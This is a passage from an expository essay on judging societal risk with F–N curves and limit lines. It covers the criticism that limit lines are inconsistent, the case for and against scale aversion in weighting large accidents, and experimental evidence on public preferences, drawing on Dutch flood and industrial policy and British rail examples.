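Suppose a coastal dike ring has 500,000 inhabitants, half of them in the part that floods, and a fifth of that half escape in time. The average flood then kills 2,000 people. If four fifths escape, it kills 500.

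The exponential shape fitted the three detailed curves available at the time fairly well. For South Holland, the assumed curve had almost the same expected number of deaths as the detailed one, and its standard deviation differed by only 2.6%. But the detailed curves were themselves models, so the agreement shows only that the short method reproduces the long one. The study acknowledges that it had no detailed estimates to check the results for all the dike rings.

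The study added the frequencies of the separate dike rings at each value of N to get a national curve. When one storm floods several rings at once, as in 1953, one should add the deaths instead, which moves the curve to the right rather than up. The study found that such joint floods significantly affect national societal risk.

Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board runs a Safety Risk Model that covers about 130 kinds of accident, including the faults that precede them. Evans compared successive versions of the model with his own estimates from accident records. The model's expected deaths per year were 0.8 to 1.3 times his for collisions with road vehicles, and 1.4 to 2.6 times his for train collisions, derailments and overruns. For the latter group, the latest version gave 2.3 deaths per year, while he estimated 0.9.

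One plausible reason is that rare, severe crashes make up a large share of the second group. A model can include crashes worse than any on record, which an average of past accidents leaves out. The model may also overestimate the risk. The comparison doesn't show which estimate is more accurate, but the two methods agree best on frequent, small accidents.

### The uncertain right-hand end

The right-hand end of the curve, which covers catastrophes, is the least certain part. In a recorded curve, it depends on very few events. The 81 fatal train accidents give a frequency of 1.5 per year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 1.9. Only one of them, the derailment at Hither Green in November 1967, killed as many as 49 people, so the interval for the frequency of such accidents runs from about once in 10 years to once in 2,000 years. This interval also assumes a constant rate, although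 the rate changed over the period.

The choice of dates matters for the same reason. If the record began in January 1968, the worst accident would be Clapham Junction in 1988, with 35 deaths, and the curve would end there. No such record includes an event close in scale to one that kills everyone alive.

A modelled curve can extend further, but only to accidents that the modellers thought of. Suppose the imaginary plant had a fifth possible accident, which would kill 10,000 people and is as rare as the one that kills 1,000. Including it raises F(1) from 0.01111 to 0.01112, a change too small to see on a graph, but it doubles F(1,000) and raises the expected deaths from 0.04 to 0.14 per year. Checking the left-hand end of the curve against experience would therefore not reveal that the worst accident had been left out.

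The assumed shape of the curve also matters most at its right end. Suppose the coastal dike ring, with an average of 2,000 deaths per flood, floods once in 1,000 years. Under the exponential formula, a flood that kills 20,000 people or more happens about once in 22 million years. If the curve instead had a slope of −1 beyond 2,000 deaths, such a flood would happen about once in 27,000 years. The two curves are identical up to 2,000 deaths, but their frequencies differ by a factor of about 800 at 20,000 deaths.

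The estimated frequency of the initial failure can also be wrong. According to a history in the American Nuclear Society's magazine, scarce data and unforeseen mishaps made early fault-tree estimates so prone to error that engineers used them only to compare designs.

Dutch river dikes are a more recent example. Engineers designed them for water levels that occur once in 1,250 years. The textbook chapter *Flood risk evaluation* reports that a national risk analysis in 2014 put their probability of failure at around 1 in 100 per year in many cases. The earlier standard was based on how often water would exceed the design level, but a dike can also fail at a lower level if water seeps underneath and washes out the soil or the slope slides. An F–N curve that used the old figure as the frequency of floods would have been more than ten times too low at every value of N.

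For industrial accidents, *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* reports that different models and engineering judgments can change the results by orders of magnitude. Since permits depend on these results, the Dutch authorities decided to prescribe a single model that leaves analysts little room for interpretation. Two analysts who study the same plant should now get similar curves. But they have less scope to use what they know about the site, and if the model underestimates a rare accident, it will do so for every plant.

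## Limit lines and the objection that they are inconsistent

An F–N curve describes a hazard but doesn't show whether it is tolerable. To settle that, regulators draw a limit line on the same diagram. Most limit lines follow one formula:

F(N) = C / N^α

Here F(N) is the highest frequency that the regulator permits for accidents that kill N or more people. The constant C is the permitted frequency at N = 1, which covers all fatal accidents. On logarithmic axes, the formula gives a straight line with slope −α. A larger C raises the line without changing its slope. If C is 0.01, accidents that kill 100 or more people may happen once in 10,000 years when α is 1, but only once in a million years when α is 2. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a Delft thesis on Dutch policy for industry and floods, gives −1 to −2 as the typical range of slopes. The choice within that range is a value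 judgement about large accidents.

The slope alone does not determine how strict a line is. The lines 0.01/N and 1/N² both permit accidents with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years. The steeper line is more lenient for smaller accidents and stricter for larger ones.

Some regulators add a cut-off to the limit line. A vertical cut-off rules out any accident that could kill more than a set number of people, however rare. A horizontal one caps the frequency of accidents, however few people they kill. Without a vertical cut-off, the line allows any death toll if the estimated frequency is low enough. With C = 0.01 and α = 2, it would allow an accident that kills a million people once in 100 trillion years, a frequency that no record could confirm. According to Jongejan, the Dutch lines for industry have no cut-offs.

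### Testing a curve against the line

A hazard passes only if its curve stays on or below the line at every N. To test this, an analyst can divide the curve's frequency by the permitted frequency at each N and check that the largest ratio does not exceed 1. She only needs to check the accident sizes on her list, because between them the curve is level while the line falls, so the ratio is highest at the right-hand end of each step.

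The imaginary plant with four possible accidents can serve as an example:

| N | F for the plant | Limit 0.01/N | Ratio | Limit 0.01/N² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01111 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.00111 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 0.0001 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 0.00011 | 0.0001 | 1.1 | 0.000001 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00000001 | 1,000 |

The plant fails both tests, exceeding the flatter line by about a tenth and the steeper one by a factor of 1,000. The largest ratio can therefore also serve as a score for how bad a risk is. Jonkman and colleagues ranked Dutch dike rings in much the same way, scoring each ring by the constant C of the line of slope −2 that just touched its curve.

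### The worst point decides

Evans and Verlander (1997) made the best-known criticism of this test in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* They argued that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023) restated the argument for a workshop of structural engineers in Trondheim, in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*.

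The test is a minimax rule, which is the basis for the charge that it leads to unreasonable conclusions. Someone who follows a minimax rule judges each option only by its worst case and picks the option whose worst case is least bad. In the test of an F–N curve, the cases are the values of N and the worst case is the largest ratio, so the rest of the curve does not affect the result.

Suppose the engineers at the imaginary plant eliminate the accidents that kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people, leaving only the one that kills one person. Expected deaths fall by three quarters, from 0.04 to 0.01 per year, but the plant's score against the line 0.01/N falls only from 1.11 to 1.

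Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, shows how much expected deaths can differ between two hazards that are both just tolerable. Under the line 0.01/N, a hazard with only one possible accident has 0.01 expected deaths per year if its curve just touches the line, whether the accident kills one person or 1,000. A hazard whose curve touches the line at every whole number up to 1,000 is also just tolerable. Its expected deaths per year equal the area under the curve, which is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075. That is about 7.5 times as many as for the first hazard.

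A steeper line doesn't remove the inconsistency. A regulator who chooses a slope of −2 presumably wants to weight accidents by the square of the number of deaths. By that measure, a hazard whose curve follows the steeper line up to 1,000 deaths is about 13 times as bad as a hazard with only one possible accident size, plotted on the same line.

Jongejan reaches a similar conclusion by considering a decision maker's preferences. Suppose she looks at a plant with two possible accidents, one that kills ten people with a probability of 1 in 100 per year and one that kills 100 with a probability of 1 in 10,000. She finds the plant just acceptable and draws her limit line along its curve, so the limit at N = 10 is 0.0101. Engineers then make the larger accident impossible. She should now accept a higher probability of the smaller accident. If she cares about expected deaths, it could rise to 0.011,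 and if she weights accidents by the square of the deaths, it could rise to 0.02. But the limit is still 0.0101, which would be right only if she thought it no worse to lose 100 people than to lose ten. The line that expresses her preferences thus depends on the curve she is judging, so she can't fix it in advance for all plants.

### Two systems judged apart and together

Evans and Verlander considered the inconsistency more serious. Evans and Høj explain that two systems that are both tolerable, or both intolerable, should remain so when combined. Two systems that are each just tolerable should be just tolerable together. The combined system's limit is the sum of the two limits, since it performs the functions of both.

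Their counterexample uses the limit line 1/N. In System 1, an accident that kills 10 people happens 0.1 times per year. In System 2, an accident that kills 100 people happens 0.01 times per year. These frequencies are far higher than any regulator would permit, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

| | F(10) | Limit at 10 | F(100) | Limit at 100 | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
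| System 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

Each system is exactly at its limit, but together they score 0.55, as if they had room for almost twice as many accidents. This happens because their curves touch the limit line at different places. System 2 uses only a tenth of its allowance at N = 10, and system 1 uses none of its allowance at N = 100. When the two are combined, each can use the allowance the other leaves unused.

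If the limits are added, intolerable systems can become tolerable when combined. For example, if accidents in both systems were 50% more frequent, each system would score 1.5 and fail, while the combination would score 0.825 and pass. The reverse cannot happen, because two curves that lie below their own lines always add up to a curve below the combined line.

Jongejan mentions that Evans and Verlander made the same point about two airlines: the verdicts on them can change if they redistribute their activities. To adapt the figures above, suppose one airline flies only small aircraft and has 0.15 crashes per year, each killing ten people. The other flies only large aircraft and has 0.015 crashes per year, each killing 100 people. Both score 1.5 and fail. If each gives half its flights to the other, each has half of both risks, scores 0.825 and passes, even though the same aircraft still fly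 the same routes and crash just as often.

### Adding up the harm instead

Evans and Verlander propose that regulators minimise *expected disutility*, or average harm. The analyst assigns each possible accident a number for how bad it would be, multiplies it by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. If that number is the number of deaths, systems 1 and 2 each have an expected disutility of one death per year, and together they have two. If the limit is one per system, they are just tolerable both separately and together. Grouping the accidents differently does not change the total, so it cannot change whether the systems are tolerable.

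The rule doesn't require counting all deaths equally. A regulator who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad can assign an accident with N deaths a disutility of N^α, with α above 1, and the results can still be added. Köhler and Høj, in *Introduction to Acceptance Criteria*, also question the idea of a fixed threshold. They treat acceptance as a choice among alternatives, which may include not going ahead. On that view, one should compare the costs and benefits of a proposed plant with those of other designs and of having no plant.

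Under the alternative, if disutility is the number of deaths, the total is the expected number of fatalities, to which a rare catastrophe adds little. Jongejan doubts that this figure captures the anxiety that large accidents cause. He also points out that adding up accidents of different sizes assumes that the harm of one doesn't depend on the others, whereas a decision maker's view of accidents that kill ten people probably depends on how many smaller accidents there are.

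These difficulties are not a reason to prefer limit lines, because a regulator who draws one also has to judge how bad large accidents are, but does so less openly. Høj calculates that if one death counts as a loss of 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of −2 implies a loss of 7 trillion francs for an accident with 1,000 deaths. A regulator who had to state that figure might want to justify it or choose a different one.

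### One site, one kilometre or one country

Before an analyst can test a curve, somebody has to decide what counts as one hazard. Suppose systems 1 and 2 are two companies, each with a limit of 1/N, and both pass. If they merge and the regulator keeps the limit at 1/N instead of doubling it, the new company scores 1.1 and fails. The owners can make it pass again by splitting it.

Dutch regulators apply the same limit line to hazardous plants of all sizes, so an owner may gain by dividing a large plant into smaller legal entities. According to Jongejan, the limit on individual risk at first prevented this. The new entities would have been neighbours, and each would almost certainly have exposed the other's site to too high an individual risk, so one would have had to close. The Dutch government dropped this provision for neighbouring plants in 2004.

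For the transport of dangerous goods, the Dutch line applies to each kilometre of a route. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes. Every kilometre of the first is exactly at the limit, while the second has one kilometre at five times the limit and the rest well below it. Only the first route passes, although the second is safer as a whole. If the other 24 kilometres of the second route are each at a tenth of the limit, its total risk is 7.4 times the limit for one kilometre, compared with 25 times for the first.

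*Societal Risk Criteria And Pipelines* (2012), by Schork, Lutostansky and Auvil, engineers at the gas company Air Products, compares two ways of testing a pipeline against a limit line. Dutch analysts test the worst kilometre in each municipality. British analysts average the frequencies per kilometre over the whole stretch where an accident could affect a community. In the paper's example of an imaginary six-kilometre stretch, some kilometres lie above the line but the average lies below it, so the stretch would fail the Dutch test and pass the British one if both used the same line. The paper warns that averaging can conceal a dangerous segment, and more so the longer the stretch. It cites an American guideline that suggests evaluating the risk to a community over 16 to 32 kilometres.

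Jongejan's routes and this pipeline concern different decisions, which is why they seem to support opposite rules. People in a town beside the pipeline need to know the risk along their own kilometre, while a ministry choosing between two routes needs to know the total risk. A limit per kilometre does not restrict the total, because a pipeline ten times as long can have ten times as many accidents and still meet the limit.

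The choice of area matters even more when one event strikes several places. Jonkman and colleagues note that analysts can calculate the societal risk of floods for a city, a province, a dike ring, a river system or the whole country. Suppose a storm floods ten dike rings at once and kills 200 people in each. If each ring has a limit of C/N², the storm may occur at a frequency of up to C/40,000. On the national diagram, it is one event with 2,000 deaths. Even if the national limit is ten times higher, at 10C/N², it permits a frequency of only C/400,000. The same storm can therefore meet the limit in every ring and still be ten times too frequent for the country. With limit lines of slope −1, the two permitted frequencies would be equal.

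### How far the replies go

Jonkman and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to establish a theoretical link between limit lines and expected utility, but reply that the lines have proved practical in Dutch industrial policy. They say policymakers can use societal risk only to decide what needs attention, treat the line as a reference value with exceptions for good reasons, or make it a legal limit. The Netherlands uses the line as a reference value for hazardous plants. An authority that permits a plant above the line has to justify its decision and, according to TU Delft, must do so even for a plant below it.

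This defence answers the minimax objection fairly well. When a curve crosses the line, officials can examine the whole curve and consider what the score leaves out. A plant that stays below 0.01/N and cannot kill more than 1,000 people has at most 0.075 expected deaths per year, so the line also works as a rough ceiling, even though it is a poor way to rank plants. The defence is weaker against the inconsistency, because a screening test is useful only if the hazards that need scrutiny fail it, and the two airlines could both pass by exchanging flights. The Dutch duty to justify risks below the line helps if officials take it seriously. Where the line is a legal limit, the score decides whether a plant is permitted, and both objections apply in full.

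Another reply is to set the limit for the whole country and divide it among the sites. TU Delft describes a Dutch proposal of this kind, which requires the expected deaths per year plus three standard deviations to stay below a national ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is three deaths per year and there are 1,000 independent sites, each with one possible accident and a frequency limit of C/N² for an accident that kills N people. An accident at the limit contributes about C to the variance, whatever N is, so the variance for all the sites is about 1,000 × C. If the accidents are rare and large, the expected deaths are negligible, and three standard deviations reach the ceiling when C is 0.001. With 2,000 sites, C would be half as large. The calculation depends on the sites being independent, which is reasonable for most chemical plants but not for dike rings in the same storm.

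Jongejan agrees that the national level should come first, but he objects to equal shares because they make sense only if the sites are broadly similar. Ideally, each site's share would depend on the cost of reducing its risk. Because that cost is hard to determine, he suggests dividing the limit in proportion to the amount of hazardous material, adjusted for how dangerous it is. In his example, six imaginary roads share a national limit of 1.5/N². The road with 36% of the adjusted quantity gets a limit of 0.54/N², and the one with 4% gets 0.06/N². He admits that the method lacks scientific rigour and offers it mainly to stimulate debate.

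Dividing a national limit by quantity removes the advantage of splitting a plant into identical parts, because each half has half the accidents and half the limit. But it does not remove the inconsistency between hazards of different kinds. If systems 1 and 2 receive equal shares of a national limit of 2/N, each is just tolerable, while the country as a whole scores 0.55. If one system gets a larger share, the other fails. The inconsistency arises because the test uses the largest ratio, and it disappears only if the regulator adds up the harm from all accidents. A regulator who wants to keep the limit line for screening can also calculate the expected disutility with little extra work, since both calculations start from the same list of accidents.

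## Scale aversion: whether deaths together count for more than deaths apart

A regulator who adds up the harm from all possible accidents, as Evans and Verlander recommend, has to decide how bad a large accident is compared with a small one. The usual approach is to give an event that kills N people a weight of N^a, where a is distinct from α, the slope of a limit line. If a = 1, one event with 100 deaths counts as much as 100 separate deaths. Deaths in one large event count for more than the same number of deaths in separate events if a is above 1, and for less if a is below 1. A regulator who chooses an exponent above 1 is scale-averse.

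| Deaths in one event | Weight at a = 0.84 | a = 1 | a = 1.4 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 100 | 48 | 100 | 631 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 331 | 1,000 | 15,849 | 1,000,000 |

Small changes in the exponent have large effects. In the town of 10,000 people, hazards A and B each cause 0.1 expected deaths per year, so they are equally bad at a = 1. Hazard B, which kills everyone at once, is 40 times as bad as hazard A at a = 1.4 and 10,000 times as bad at a = 2.

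Economists usually call scale aversion "catastrophe aversion". Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define it without choosing a formula. Among risks with the same expected deaths, they call one more catastrophic than another if it shifts probability from middling death tolls to very low and very high ones. A scale-averse person prefers the less catastrophic risk. Expected deaths must be held equal because even someone who simply counts lives would rather prevent an accident that kills 300 people than an accident that kills one.

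One example is the rule that the American president and vice president do not fly together. If each flight has a probability p of crashing, the expected number of deaths is 2p whether they share a plane or not. On one plane, both die with probability p. On two planes, both die only with probability p², but the chance of losing at least one of them nearly doubles. In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they split up, one of them boards the defective plane. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that all of them are safe, and almost no chance that some die and others survive to mourn them. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together. The two cases differ because a country has reason to fear losing both leaders at once, while a family may have more reason to fear that a death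 will separate them.

### The exponent and the slope of a limit line

The exponent a sets how the weighted harm of one event grows with its death toll, N. The slope of a limit line, α, sets how fast the permitted frequency falls as the death toll rises. The two match for a hazard with only one possible accident size. A limit line permits such an accident at a frequency of up to C/N^α, so its weighted harm at the limit is C/N^α × N^a. This is the same for every N only if a equals α.

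For that kind of hazard, a line of slope −1 permits the same expected deaths per year whether the accident kills one person or 1,000, so analysts usually call that slope neutral. Rheinberger and Treich take any steeper line, such as the Dutch one of slope −2, as a sign that the regulator is scale-averse.

Most hazards have accidents of several sizes, and even a line of slope −1 is not neutral for them. For example, Høj's two hazards both just touched the line 0.01/N, but the one with many accident sizes had about 7.5 times as many expected deaths as the one with a single size.

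Plotting each accident size separately instead of cumulatively can also cause confusion. Along the curve C/N, the frequency of accidents that kill exactly N people is C/N − C/(N + 1), which is roughly C/N². The same hazard therefore has a slope of −1 on an F–N diagram and about −2 on a graph of the separate frequencies. The steeper slope is not evidence of scale aversion. Accidents with 10 to 99 deaths still contribute about as many expected deaths as accidents with 100 to 999.

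### Losses beyond the deaths themselves

The main argument for an exponent above 1 is that a disaster does damage beyond the deaths it causes. HSE's *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* quotes the regulator's description of hazards that could have "adverse repercussions for the institutions" that protect people, such as Parliament or the government of the day. After an event with many deaths, people may stop trusting the bodies that were supposed to prevent it. A very large disaster can also destroy institutions. Rheinberger and Treich cite Jonathan Wiener's points that courts could hardly operate after a large asteroid collision and that the Maldives could not fully insure against their islands sinking.

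The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the argument with three imaginary problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The first carries a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third kills 200 people for certain. Sunstein would deal with the first problem before the others. He argues that losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the American population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. He also worries that officials would give the first problem the lowest priority, because people often neglect severe but improbable dangers.

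At a = 1.4, the weighted harm of the three problems is about 418,000, 2,200 and 1,700, so the formula's result matches Sunstein's view of the first. But it makes the second problem a third worse than the last. A country that loses 400 people carries on much as it does after losing 200, so fear of social collapse doesn't justify that difference. If the extra harm begins when hospitals are full or the government stops working, a single exponent for all death tolls describes it badly.

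In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff make a different argument, that accidents are signals of future trouble. If a reactor fails in a way that its designers thought impossible, people have reason to think that similar reactors are more dangerous than they had believed. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that no function of the number of deaths is adequate, including one that gives large accidents extra weight. What an accident reveals depends on its cause, and a small accident can reveal a great deal. The partial core melt at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, so N^a gives it a weight of zero whatever the exponent, yet it changed how regulators thought about reactor safety.

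### The price of extra weight

A person who dies in an accident loses just as much however many others die with her, but under the formula, that number greatly affects how much her life counts. At a = 2, an accident with 100 deaths has a weight of 10,000 and one with 99 deaths has a weight of 9,801, so saving one of the 100 victims counts 199 times as much as saving someone who would have died alone. At a = 1.4, it counts about nine times as much.

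Giving extra weight to deaths that occur together can also lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a safety budget can prevent either one accident with 100 deaths or 600 separate deaths. At a = 1.4, the accident has a weight of 631 and the separate deaths have a total weight of 600, so the regulator prevents the accident, and 500 more people die than if she had prevented the separate deaths. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis avoids this by multiplying expected deaths by a fixed sum per death, which was about $8 million at the US Environmental Protection Agency when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. A proposal to multiply the weighted deaths by that sum instead would put the loss from a 100-death accident at about $5 billion rather than $800 million.

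A scale-averse rule can rank an option as better when it is worse for everybody. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people both die or both live. Each has a 50% risk of death, and at a = 2 the weighted harm is 0.5 × 4, or 2. A second arrangement has an 80% chance that exactly one of them dies, with each equally likely to be the one, and a 20% chance that both die. Each person's risk is now 60%, but the weighted harm is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.6. The rule ranks the second arrangement as better, although both people would choose the first if they cared only about their own survival. This violates what economists call the Pareto principle, that an option that is better for everyone is better overall. Rheinberger and Treich list such violations among the drawbacks of judging risks by their final death tolls.

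Ekenberg, Boman and Linnerooth-Bayer (1997), in *Catastrophic Risk Evaluation*, discuss the charge that it is immoral to value lives lost together more than the same lives lost separately. They also report Linnerooth-Bayer's reply that the charge does not account for people's preferences about whether they face a danger together or independently. Schelling's family has such a preference, but it favours a shared fate, so the reply gives no general support to an exponent above 1.

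A defender of scale aversion can answer that the extra weight accounts for harm to survivors and their institutions, and does not make any victim more valuable. That is a sound reason to count such harm, but estimating it directly is better than raising N to a power. If hospitals would fail after a large accident, the analyst can estimate how many more people would die and add them to the toll. An analyst who does this and also keeps a high exponent may count the same losses twice.

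### Keeney's result

Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for treating people equally points towards an exponent below 1. He assumed that a decision maker judges policies by the number of deaths they might cause and, other things being equal, wants individual risks to be as even as possible. He proved that she must then be risk-prone about deaths, meaning that she prefers a gamble between no deaths and many to the certainty of a number in between.

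A two-person example shows why. Under one policy, the first person certainly dies and the second is safe. Under the other, each has an independent 50% risk of dying.

| Number of deaths | First person bears all the risk | Both share the risk equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |

The expected number of deaths is one under either policy. Someone who wants equal risks chooses the second. Half of the time, that policy also causes exactly one death, so the two policies differ only in the other half, when the first still causes one death and the second is equally likely to cause none or two. Her choice therefore shows that she prefers an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death.

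Under the weight N^a, the certain death has a weight of 1 and the coin toss has an average weight of 2^a/2, so the toss is better only if a is below 1. At a = 2, the equal policy has a weighted harm of 1.5, compared with 1 for the policy that dooms the first person.

The same reasoning works when other people are already certain to die. If 10 others will die, someone who prefers equal risks between the remaining two must prefer a coin toss between 10 and 12 deaths to the certainty of 11. The same holds for any number of other deaths, so she must always prefer a gamble to a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths. For instance, she would prefer a 10% chance that all 100 people in a village die to the certain death of 10 of them.

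Few people who favour equal risks would welcome that last conclusion. One assumption they could give up is independence, because the conflict that Bernard and colleagues describe can disappear if evening out the risks also lowers the correlation between them.

The other candidate is the assumption that only the number of deaths matters. Suppose exactly one of two people must die, and an official can either name the victim or toss a coin. One person dies in both cases, so no function of the number of deaths can distinguish them, yet most people would consider the coin toss fairer. Someone who values fair chances for their own sake can prefer the coin toss and still be scale-averse about total deaths. Keeney's proof shows only that a single function of the death toll cannot express both attitudes.

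### What people choose

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers often assumed that the public was scale-averse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that people seemed to accept a much greater toll from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. The engineers based this partly on the fact that severe accidents are rarer than mild ones, which they took as a sign of what society will tolerate. But severe accidents may also be rarer because more things have to go wrong at once, or because they are cheaper to prevent for each life saved. Experiments test the claim more directly, since they can ask people to choose between risks with the same average death toll.

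When expected deaths are equal, most participants in most of these experiments do not show scale aversion. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. In 13, people preferred the more catastrophic option, in three they preferred the less catastrophic one, and three were mixed. All the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so the results are weak evidence about attitudes to disasters on the scale of Sunstein's first problem.

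Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the accidents that kill one person, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered the expected number of deaths by 10%, which should have made that option more attractive.

In a study of safety on the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people how far they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate ones. Only 20% agreed. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 67% thought the separate accidents were worse, though someone who considered the two equally bad would also have had reason to disagree with the statement. When participants then had to decide how to spend a safety budget, 23% favoured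 preventing large accidents over small ones. Scale aversion was a minority view in both answers, among people thinking about a railway where large accidents are a real possibility.

The Swiss economist Christoph Rheinberger measured the exponent in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010). He notes that many government agencies give extra weight to large accidents to reflect society's aversion to them, without evidence that lay people want this. In one experiment, participants compared pairs of gambles and adjusted a death toll until both gambles seemed equally bad. Each answer became the starting point for the next pair, which produced a series of death tolls at equal steps of perceived harm. If each step takes more additional deaths than the last, the exponent is below 1. It was below 1 for most participants, as it was in a Swedish study by Abrahamsson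 and Johansson (2006) that used the same method with up to 1,000 deaths.

Rheinberger also had people choose between road safety scenarios that differed in the number of deaths and the frequency of accidents. From these choices he estimated an exponent of 0.84. At that exponent, an accident with six deaths counts as much as 4.5 separate deaths, and one with 100 deaths as much as 48. The figure of 48 is a long extrapolation, because the scenarios covered only one to six deaths a year.

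### Fairness, wording and dread

Some of these choices may have little to do with the size of accidents. In an experiment by Keller and Sarin (1988), 53 participants divided a scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a fatal disease. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% risk of dying, or give all the serum to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. The expected number of deaths was ten in both cases, and 52 participants chose equal doses.

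The result counts as evidence against scale aversion because equal doses are technically the more catastrophic option, but only slightly. The standard deviation of the death toll is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 without, a difference that nobody would notice. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched the choices almost perfectly. The participants wanted to treat the islanders equally, and we can infer almost nothing from their answers about whether they would mind a large accident.

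A cleaner test compares the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 with an independent 1 in 100 risk of death for each member. If the victim is chosen at random, both options give everyone the same individual risk and have the same expected number of deaths. Under independent risks, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people die. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), found that 100 of 118 people accepted the certain death, which is the scale-averse choice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. Clear majorities in opposite directions suggest that people have no firm view and respond to details of how the question is presented.

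The wording of a question affects which risks people choose. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme leads to exactly 400 deaths, while the other offers a one in three chance that nobody dies and a two in three chance that all 600 do. When the description mentioned lives saved, 72% of participants chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% when it mentioned deaths. Druckman (2001) described the same programmes in terms of both deaths and lives saved, and 43% chose the certain outcome. An exponent estimated from only one version of such a question therefore partly reflects the wording.

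The kind of hazard matters too. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found scale aversion in a study of electricity generation in which a nuclear accident could kill 4,000 to 20,000 people. Participants focused on the number of deaths in an accident and neglected its probability. Rheinberger's participants considered road accidents, which are familiar and which drivers feel they can control. The two studies differ in both the hazard and the number of deaths, so we can't tell whether Itaoka's participants were averse to large accidents or to nuclear ones.

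Officials seem more scale-averse than the public. Hubert and colleagues (1991) asked 22 senior French administrators what probability would make an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with ten. Someone who counts all deaths equally would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The administrators' answers showed strong scale aversion, though the sample was small and its members were responsible for local safety. In a Swedish study of traffic safety by Carlsson and colleagues (2012), members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each. Among administrators, about 40% prioritized large accidents, about 40% prioritized small ones, and the rest had no preference.

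Rheinberger's participants said that a planner should be held responsible for a series of small accidents, but they attributed a rare large one to chance. Officials, however, may expect to be blamed for a disaster.

### Whether regulators should follow these preferences

The weight a regulator should give these answers depends on what explains them. Rheinberger and Treich consider a dislike of unequal outcomes perhaps the most important motive. If everyone shares the same fate, nobody is singled out to die. Experiments with real money give this some support. Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that people would pay significantly more to insure against a loss that might strike them alone than against one that would strike others at the same time. A regulator could reasonably take such a preference into account, although losing money is very different from dying.

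Another explanation is that people can't grasp large numbers emotionally, so the thousandth death affects them less than the first. Psychologists call this psychophysical numbing. If it explains an exponent of 0.84, the exponent reflects a limit of human feeling, and a regulator has no more reason to adopt it than to adopt an exaggerated fear of flying. The tendency to overweight small probabilities should have the opposite effect, making rare disasters seem worse, but in these experiments other motives apparently outweigh it.

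The British government faced this question in practice when it had to decide how much to spend on preventing different kinds of death. HSE commissioned *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), a study of "dread risks", causes of death that people fear more than others. In one part of the project, 78 people in small groups compared increases in their own risk of dying from different causes. Someone who is indifferent between an extra risk of 10 in 50 million from one cause and 30 in 50 million from another gives three times as much weight to avoiding the first. Participants made these comparisons first without knowing the causes and again after learning them, so that the researchers could separate dread from the level of risk.

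Participants clearly dreaded train accidents, fires in public places, drowning and murder, but they were also less concerned about causes that were already very unlikely to kill them, which roughly offset the dread. The researchers recommended a uniform value of £1.38 million for each death prevented, the figure already in use for roads. Because participants considered only their own chances of dying, this part of the project could not detect scale aversion.

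A second part asked people to choose as citizens between safety measures that would prevent 10, 15, 25 or 50 deaths. The measures also differed in the victims' ages, how long they would suffer before death, and who was to blame, and the choices depended mainly on these three factors. Varying the number of deaths prevented does not test scale aversion either, because saving more lives is better on any view. Participants also gave preventing rail deaths clear priority over preventing car deaths, but this seems to reflect blame more than an aversion to accidents that kill many people together. In the scenarios, the car drivers were to blame for their own deaths and the rail passengers were not. When the researchers used their statistical model to predict the choices with blameless car users, a rail death counted only 1.16 times as much as a car death.

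## Dutch limits for industry and floods

Dutch policy on hazardous industry is strongly scale-averse. Authorities compare the societal risk of a site, which they call group risk, with a line of slope −2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths should be a hundred times rarer. A separate limit protects each person who lives nearby. Dutch engineers have also proposed both kinds of test for floods, but the government gave societal risk a smaller role in flood policy.

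### The figures for industrial sites

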